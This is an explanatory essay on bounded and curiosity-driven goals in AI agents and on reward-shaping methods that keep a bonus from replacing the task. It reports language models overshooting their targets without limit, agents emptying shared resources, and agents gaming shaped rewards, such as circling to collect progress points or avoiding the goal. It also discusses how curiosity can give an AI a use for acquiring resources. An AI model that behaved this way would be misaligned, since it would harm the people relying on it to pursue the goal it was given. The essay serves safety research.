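Experiments with language models show a less philosophical way a bounded goal can fail. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, very simple tasks. In one, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target. At each step the quantity changed at random by between −5 and 3, and the model replied with a whole number to add. The model received 1 point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. It had access to the rules, its scores and everything that had happened so far. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

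Both models usually managed this well. They had more trouble with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. When a level was high, the models could add nothing and let the random changes bring it down, as they had done with a single quantity.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for 41 steps. Then it started adding 3 or 4 units of the second at every step, although it no longer needed any, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, the second quantity was already 301 above its target at step 30. The model then added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps, kept increasing the amount in this way with a few interruptions, and finished 10,978 above the target. On the next-to-last step, it earned 325 points for adding 325 units and was penalized about 110,000 points for the excess.

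A third job had no upper targets, but returns diminished. The model could divide 10 units per step between two stores. Each unit earned less the fuller its store was, and the model lost points if the stores were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. The last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 in the other store. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions helped, but even with it, GPT-4o mini put everything into one store from the sixth step of one run.

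Pihlakas and Kuriakose show selected runs and report no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how often such things happened. Some runs went well from start to finish. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover. In one published run, GPT-4o mini partly recovered by waiting while an excess of 48 units fell to 31, but then it began adding 5 units at a time again.

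*BioBlue* describes the models as resembling runaway optimisers and suggests that they may fall back on maximising when they are unsure. The details fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the models were continuing patterns in their own actions. A true maximiser of the quantity would have added a million units at the first step, which nothing prevented, and a maximiser of points would never have gone so far beyond the target. The series 15, 20, 25, 30 looks like somebody continuing a number pattern. In other runs, GPT-4o mini kept repeating 2, 3, 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 0 and 7. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this kind of explanation, in which models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions. It is still unclear why this should happen only with several goals.

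If the models were copying themselves, the experiment is little evidence about whether they have a drive to acquire resources. It does show that a reward with the right shape isn't enough to produce the behaviour it favours. Metoyer's grid-world agents also failed to do what their bounded reward favoured, but the comparison is limited because Metoyer trained agents on the reward, whereas these models only read their scores as text. Both models are also very weak by the standards of late 2026, so the runs don't indicate what a current model would do.

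*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives more recent evidence on restraint over long periods, from groups of language-model agents that share a renewable stock for 120 rounds. With the paper's proposed method, the agents kept a fishery at full capacity until the last few rounds and then fished it empty, which was the best strategy because leftover fish were worth nothing to them. They did worse in a pasture scenario and a pollution scenario, where half of the runs were over by round 12 and round 28 respectively. In those two scenarios, the agents took almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round.

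These agents were collecting as much as they could over the whole game, so they weren't satiable. But their fishery illustrates a risk of deadlines, which remove the reason to leave anything behind as well as the reason to keep checking.

### When the goal is to find out

Curiosity can lead an agent to seek equipment in the same way, even when it has no doubt about whether a task is finished. *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was open at the time, and turns everything around it into computers to do so. Its question has an answer, so apart from some residual doubt it would be done once it had a proof. An agent that wants to find things out in general has no such end point.

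The coin of unknown bias shows roughly how the robot's needs would grow. After 10,000 tosses, its estimate of the bias is typically off by about 0.005. It needs a million tosses to get one more decimal place, and 100 million to get the next. To an agent that values information by the bit, each extra decimal place is worth the same, about 3.3 bits, but takes a hundred times as many tosses as the one before. To keep adding decimal places, the robot would soon need more hands, and then a factory, to toss coins faster.

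A penalty for each toss stops the curious robot from tossing the same coin forever, just as a penalty for each check stopped the robot with the gauge. If a bit is worth 1 point and each toss loses 0.0001 points, the robot gives up on the coin after about 7,200 tosses. It can then pick up a different coin, whose first toss brings 0.28 bits, thousands of times as much as another toss of the old one. The penalty therefore ends the robot's interest in a particular question but not its general curiosity, as long as the world has more questions. This is the main difference from residual doubt. The robot with the gauge had at most 0.2 points left to gain, however much equipment it acquired, while the curious robot gains more with every new coin and can toss twice as many with twice as many hands.

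A designer could give a robot an open-ended use for resources without intending to. The designer might add curiosity only to help the robot learn, but if the finished robot still had the drive, it would have a use for more resources even though its need for charge was satiable. Whether the robot would act on this incentive depends on how strong the drive was and what the robot was able to do. The experiments with curious agents don't test this argument about incentives, because they took place in video games and small grids, where there was nothing to acquire.

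### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has drawn the opposite conclusion. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest approach was to build an AI that is maximally curious and tries to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. In late 2025, he again named curiosity, along with truth and beauty, as one of the most important things for an AI to value.

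This argument has some merit. The knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues describe avoids situations in which it could learn nothing more. Destroying the only known civilisation would make many questions permanently unanswerable, and a patient agent of this kind would at least try to answer them first. That is an advantage over a paperclip maximiser, which has no use for people at any stage.

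In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise two objections to building an AI that cares only about truth. First, nobody knows how to give an AI precisely that desire. Second, even if somebody did, happy, healthy and free people are not the most efficient means of producing truths, so the AI would use the materials to produce truths more efficiently.

The second objection is stronger, and the history of psychology illustrates it. Nissen's interest in his rats kept him from neglecting them, but it didn't stop him from using the electrified grid on them. Interest also fades. An agent rewarded for learning gets less reward from people as it gets better at predicting them, and it might come to prefer a recording or a simulation, which takes fewer resources to keep and is easier to rerun.

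Musk's conclusion holds only if the AI would keep learning more from people than from any other use of the same land and energy, and would learn the most from them when they were thriving. Neither condition is obviously true. Someone who wants an AI to preserve humanity would do better to make humanity's preservation part of its goal than to hope that it follows from curiosity.

### Does advanced AI need to be curious?

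Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, thinks designers may not be able to leave curiosity out, even if it is risky. His online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) separates the drives an AI would need to become generally intelligent, such as curiosity, from other drives that humans happen to have, such as altruism. A developer who cared only about capability would therefore have a reason to install curiosity but not altruism.

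Byrnes sees a risk that the AI will then want to satisfy its curiosity as an end in itself, even where this conflicts with what people want. He offers this as a judgement about how such systems would have to learn. The evidence on artificial agents gives it some support early in learning, when an agent can't yet tell which knowledge will be useful, but less support later. A planner that foresees the use of a new charger will look for it without any taste for novelty. An AI might therefore need the drive only early in learning, though it may have acquired interests of its own by the time it no longer needs the drive.

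Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that an AI can't surpass people at all kinds of tasks unless it keeps producing new discoveries. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable, meaning that the products keep surprising the observer but become easier to predict as the observer studies earlier ones. A television showing random pictures isn't open-ended, because studying the earlier pictures doesn't help the observer predict later ones. Nor is a system that stops when it has done enough, because it no longer produces anything new.

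On this view satiation is a defect, at least in the system as a whole, but no single part of the system needs an insatiable drive. Biological evolution has produced new species for billions of years without any drive to do so, and science continues even though each scientist stops work at the end of the day. A developer could likewise run an endless search as a series of limited jobs, each with its own budget, and decide after each one whether to run the next. The search would then use only the resources that somebody chose to give it, unless it produced an agent that acquired more on its own.

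Advocates of open-ended search have raised the safety problem themselves. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described a tension between control and creativity. Designers value such a system because it produces results they didn't foresee, which also means they can't check in advance that all of those results will be safe. Hughes and colleagues add that people can guide the system only as long as they understand what it makes.

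## Methods that keep the bonus from replacing the goal

A designer may need a curiosity bonus to get the robot through training, yet want a finished robot that stays on its charger when it has nothing to do. The simplest plan is to shrink the bonus as training goes on. The robot learns from

task reward + ζ × bonus

where ζ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. After that only the task reward counts, so the bonus can no longer affect which behaviour is best.

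The hard part is deciding when to end the bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an RND bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* that faded to zero by the midpoint of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero and didn't recover in the second half. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so if the robot hasn't found the charger when the bonus ends, it goes back to searching at random.

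In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues compared several methods across 61 Atari games and found that a gradually shrinking bonus beat a constant one. But some games need more exploration late in training. In *Carnival*, scores jumped near the end, when an adaptive method increased the bonus's weight again.

### Two policies

A designer can also train two policies, one on the task reward plus the bonus and one on the task reward alone, and deploy only the second, so that the bonus is never part of the deployed policy's reward. Norman and Clune used a similar split for their bandit agents, and Cohen and colleagues had a mentor do the exploring.

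This takes more experience, because PPO improves a policy using that policy's own recent actions, so two policies need twice the practice. They can share it if they behave alike, but then the explorer can't stray far from what the other policy already does. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method that holds the two policies close together. On the games where RND had beaten plain PPO, that method averaged 1.5 on a scale based on PPO's own scores, while a single policy with the bonus averaged 427. The margin of error on the second figure is wide, from 87 to 852, but even 87 is far above 1.5. A likely reason for the gap is that the method keeps pulling the explorer back towards a task policy that has never scored and so has learned nothing useful.

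Chen and colleagues' own method, EIPO, puts a condition on the explorer instead. The explorer should collect as much task reward plus bonus as it can, provided that

explorer's task return = best possible task return

Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so EIPO uses the task policy's return as a stand-in. The explorer trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and the algorithm adjusts α along the way. When the explorer earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus matters less. When it earns more, α falls.

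EIPO was tested in a small maze with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where red dots appeared in new places every episode. Agents with a constant RND bonus kept going after the dots and did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for the first half-million frames, levelled off while the agent was discovering the reward, and rose after about a million frames.

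On the Atari games, an EIPO agent had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the task reward alone, compared with 49% for an agent trained with a constant bonus. Chen and colleagues also searched for the best constant weight on several games, but EIPO still did better, apparently because the best weight changes during training. With a different bonus, the gains were less consistent. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because the task policy may be far from optimal.

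Even if EIPO met its condition perfectly, a robot with a satiable task would keep exploring after the task was satisfied. Many policies keep the battery full equally well, and the condition allows all of them, so the explorer will pick whichever one earns the largest bonus. It may roam the building all day as long as it comes back in time to charge. To get a robot that stays put, the designer would have to use the task policy and discard the explorer.

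### Rewarding a change in a score

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts, it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. The following year Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to prevent this, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the task reward

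F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The robot gains points for moving to a state with a higher score and loses them for moving back.

Suppose the score is 0 where the robot starts and goes up by 1 for each square closer to the charger. With γ at 0.9, the robot rolls two squares towards the charger and two squares back:

| Move | Score before | Score after | Addition | Addition, discounted to the start |
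|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square closer | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Another square closer | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| One square back | 2 | 1 | −1.1 | −0.891 |
| Back to the start | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.729 |

The last column adds up to 0. If the designer had given 1 point for each square closer and taken nothing away for going back, the robot would have earned 1.9 points on this trip and could have kept repeating the trip to earn more.

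Over any path of T steps, the discounted additions come to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the scores are bounded. Only the starting score remains, and no action can change it. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, among additions that depend only on a single step, no other form preserves the best policy in every possible environment.

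If the run does end, the first term remains and depends on where the robot finishes. For example, if the day ends after ten steps with the robot next to the charger, on a square that scores 3, that term is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 3, or about 1.05 points. The robot might therefore park there instead of finishing a job worth 1 point. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard fix, which Grześ published in 2017. The designer counts the final score as zero, so the last step removes the leftover bonus.

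A bonus that cancels out can still help, because the robot gets the points before it loses them. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping has the same effect as adding each state's score to its initial value estimate. The robot starts by guessing that squares near the charger are good, and experience corrects the guess if it is wrong.

### A score for what the agent knows

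A score that depends only on the robot's position can't reward it for having learned something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the score depend on the agent's whole history:

F = γΦ(history now) − Φ(history one step ago)

They prove that this is safe when the designer is searching for the best way to learn, because every learning strategy starts from the same empty history. In one test, an outer algorithm trained agents to play ten pulls of a two-armed bandit, where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Agents tended to explore too much at first, so the researchers scored each history by how often the agent had pulled the first arm that gave a reward. This sped up training, and the agents still learned the best strategy. When the researchers instead gave that count directly as a reward, the agents stuck with the first arm that had rewarded them, even when it was the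 10% arm.

Ordinary training needs two more conditions. The score must never fall, and it must have a ceiling. A capped count of places visited meets both. Suppose the robot's score is 0.1 for each different square it has ever visited, up to 400 squares, so the ceiling is 40. Over a day of N steps, the additions come to

γᴺ × score in the evening − score in the morning

The morning score is fixed, so the robot can gain at most γᴺ times the day's rise in score from curiosity. With a 100-step day and γ at 0.99, γᴺ is about 0.37. On its first day, the robot might see 100 new squares and gain 3.7 points. Once it has seen 398 squares, it can gain at most 0.07 points. After 400, it can gain nothing, even if someone moves it to a building with 10,000 squares.

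Lidayan and colleagues prove the general version. If a score only rises and has a ceiling, its increases must eventually become small. From then on, the best policy for the combined reward is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This kind of curiosity is satiable by construction, and the designer sets the limit. The sum of 1/√n over all visits wouldn't qualify because it has no ceiling. A count that restarts every morning wouldn't qualify either, because it falls at each restart.

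The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once the robot has seen its 400 squares, each step adds 0.99 × 40 − 40, or −0.4 points, whatever the robot does. This is harmless if the day has a fixed length, but a robot that could end its day early would have a reason to do so. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by applying all the remaining additions at once when an episode ends.

They tested this kind of count on an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The agent tried more levers than an agent that relied on random choice, and it still settled on the right one. When it got a bonus for varied choices instead, it kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

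Prediction error can't serve as the score because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity based on prediction error into two parts. One is an ordinary potential based on how unfamiliar a place is to a model that stays fixed during the episode. The other is a score for the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of test cases. The robot would then gain nothing by standing in front of a noisy television. They recommend refreshing the fixed model and the test cases regularly so that learning doesn't stagnate, but each refresh could give a satisfied robot something new to seek.

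### The difference from drive reduction

Homeostatic reward also depends on the change in a bounded quantity. If the score is minus the drive D, shaping adds

D(before) − γD(after)

which differs from homeostatic reward only by the γ. Without discounting the two are the same. With discounting, they lead to very different behaviour.

Under shaping, a robot with a drive of 4 and a discount factor γ of 0.9 earns 4 points if it relieves the drive at once. If it never relieves the drive, it earns 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 points at every step, which also adds up to 4 after discounting. Shaping therefore adds no incentive to charge. Under homeostatic reward, the robot would earn nothing for leaving the drive unrelieved.

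The homeostatic reward is the shaping reward minus (1 − γ)D(after), a small penalty at every step for whatever drive remains. That penalty makes staying near the set point a goal. A designer should include the penalty if they want the robot to need charge, and leave it out if the score is only there to guide the robot towards some other task.

### Taking the bonus back

Designers would also like to use the many curiosity bonuses that are not changes in a score. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed converting these bonuses by giving the agent its usual bonus throughout the episode and subtracting the whole amount at the last step. The total bonus then can't depend on what the agent did, provided that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

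Discounting makes this deduction larger the later it comes. If γ is 0.99 and the bonuses are worth 5 points at the start of the episode, the deduction must also be worth 5 points at the start. That makes it about 13.5 points after 100 steps and about 115,000 after 1,000. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long, agents trained this way never scored a point, though the 2025 study ran each version only once.

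A successor method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. On the same game, a delay of one step worked best. With that delay, a robot that earned 1 point for entering a new room would lose 1.01 points on its next move, so the bonus would give it little guidance. These agents also did worse than agents with the uncorrected bonus.

The 2025 method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best for the task. Suppose that going straight to the charger is worth 10 points and a detour through a new room is worth 9. A bonus of 3 would raise the detour to 12, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1, which keeps the detour slightly worse. With this limit, the bonus can depend on the agent's actions and continue indefinitely.

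The proof requires good estimates of each action's value, but a learner's early estimates are poor. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried phasing in the correction. That version scored highest and beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each, by a margin that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. This evidence is encouraging but modest, since they tried several versions on one game.

### Curiosity with a "homeostatic" term

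A method with a promising name turns out to do something else. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, wanted to balance an animal's curiosity against its need for familiar patterns that keep it fed and warm. Their reward is

r = error of model 1 − α × error of model 2

Both models predict where the agent will be next, but model 2 also receives the action the agent will take there. This action helps model 2 when the agent has settled habits. For example, a robot that is about to plug itself in is probably at the charger. The bonus is therefore largest where model 1 predicts poorly but the agent's habits let model 2 predict well.

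They tested α from 0 to 7 in a simulated space with three rooms. With α at 7, the agent spent more time near the doors, where movement was hardest to predict, and its model of the whole space improved. The model's error was 0.87, higher than the 0.67 for an agent that moved at random. The random agent had an advantage because every episode began in a random place. When all episodes began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than agents using any version of the reward.

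The second term is a preference for familiar situations. It has no set point, so no amount of familiarity satisfies the agent. Neither experiment included a task reward, so they don't show whether the term would protect one.

### How bonuses changed behaviour

Most studies of bonuses measure only the score. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) also recorded where trained agents spent their time. They used small grid puzzles, most of which PPO could learn without a bonus, so that they had ordinary behaviour for comparison. They tested bonuses for rarely visited states, policy randomness and prediction error, each with and without the GRM correction.

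The table shows how much each agent's use of the grid differed from that of an agent trained without a bonus. A value of 0 means the two agents spent the same share of their time on each square, and 2 means they never used the same square. At 0.5, an agent would have to spend a quarter of its time on different squares to match the one trained without a bonus.

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
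|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Rare states, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Randomness | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Randomness, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prediction error, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

All the bonuses noticeably changed behaviour. The correction brought agents closer to ordinary behaviour in 5 of the 12 comparisons and moved them further from it in 7.

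A large difference isn't always bad, because the agents trained without a bonus often had poor habits. In the empty room, agents with the randomness bonus differed a lot from agents without one, mainly by taking a better route to the goal. The table also doesn't show how much two agents trained without a bonus would differ from each other, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

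The effect on learning was mixed too. Agents solved the two-door puzzle in 8 of 10 runs without a bonus, 10 when rewarded for rare states, and 7 when the correction was added to that reward. On a larger key-and-door map, only agents rewarded for rare states succeeded, in 4 runs without the correction and 6 with it. With ten runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. In the four rooms, almost every bonus lowered the task reward, and the agents seemed to waste time looking around rooms they should have left.

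The correction guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but many of these agents, with or without a bonus, hadn't found that policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that such a guarantee may have no visible effect in a short training run.

### Safe additions that don't help

Bahrpeyma similarly notes that the theorems identify additions to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged, but don't guarantee that an addition speeds up learning. Metoyer's agents had already shown how far a learner can fall short of the best policy under a bounded reward.

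Lidayan and colleagues give an example with a simulated car in a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so the car has to build up speed by first climbing the opposite slope. It loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. When they rewarded the car at each step for its distance from the bottom, it learned to climb further but then avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonus points. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal, but the car learned no faster than with no bonus. They suspect this was because the car lost points whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain speed.

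They then used the greatest distance the car had ever reached, smoothed over time. This score never falls when the car rolls back, and it has a maximum because the valley has a fixed width. Both potentials were safe, but only this one helped the car explore further and learn to reach the goal sooner.

Some details that make no difference in the theory matter in practice. Adding the same constant to every state's score shouldn't change anything important, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which it measurably changed how well neural networks learned. Stored experience can also cause errors when the designer revises the scores during training. Revising them is safe as long as each addition to the reward uses the score the first state had when the robot left it and the score the second state had when the robot arrived. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the robot moves from a square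 scoring 2 to one scoring 3 and gains 1 point. If the program later raises the second square's score to 5 and updates only that score in the stored step, the robot learns from a gain of 3 points, and no later step cancels the extra 2.

A useful score may also require knowledge of the task. The car's score worked because the researchers knew that the car had to climb, and that climbing the wrong slope would help. A count of squares visited requires no such knowledge, but it doesn't show the robot which unexplored corridor is likely to have a charger.
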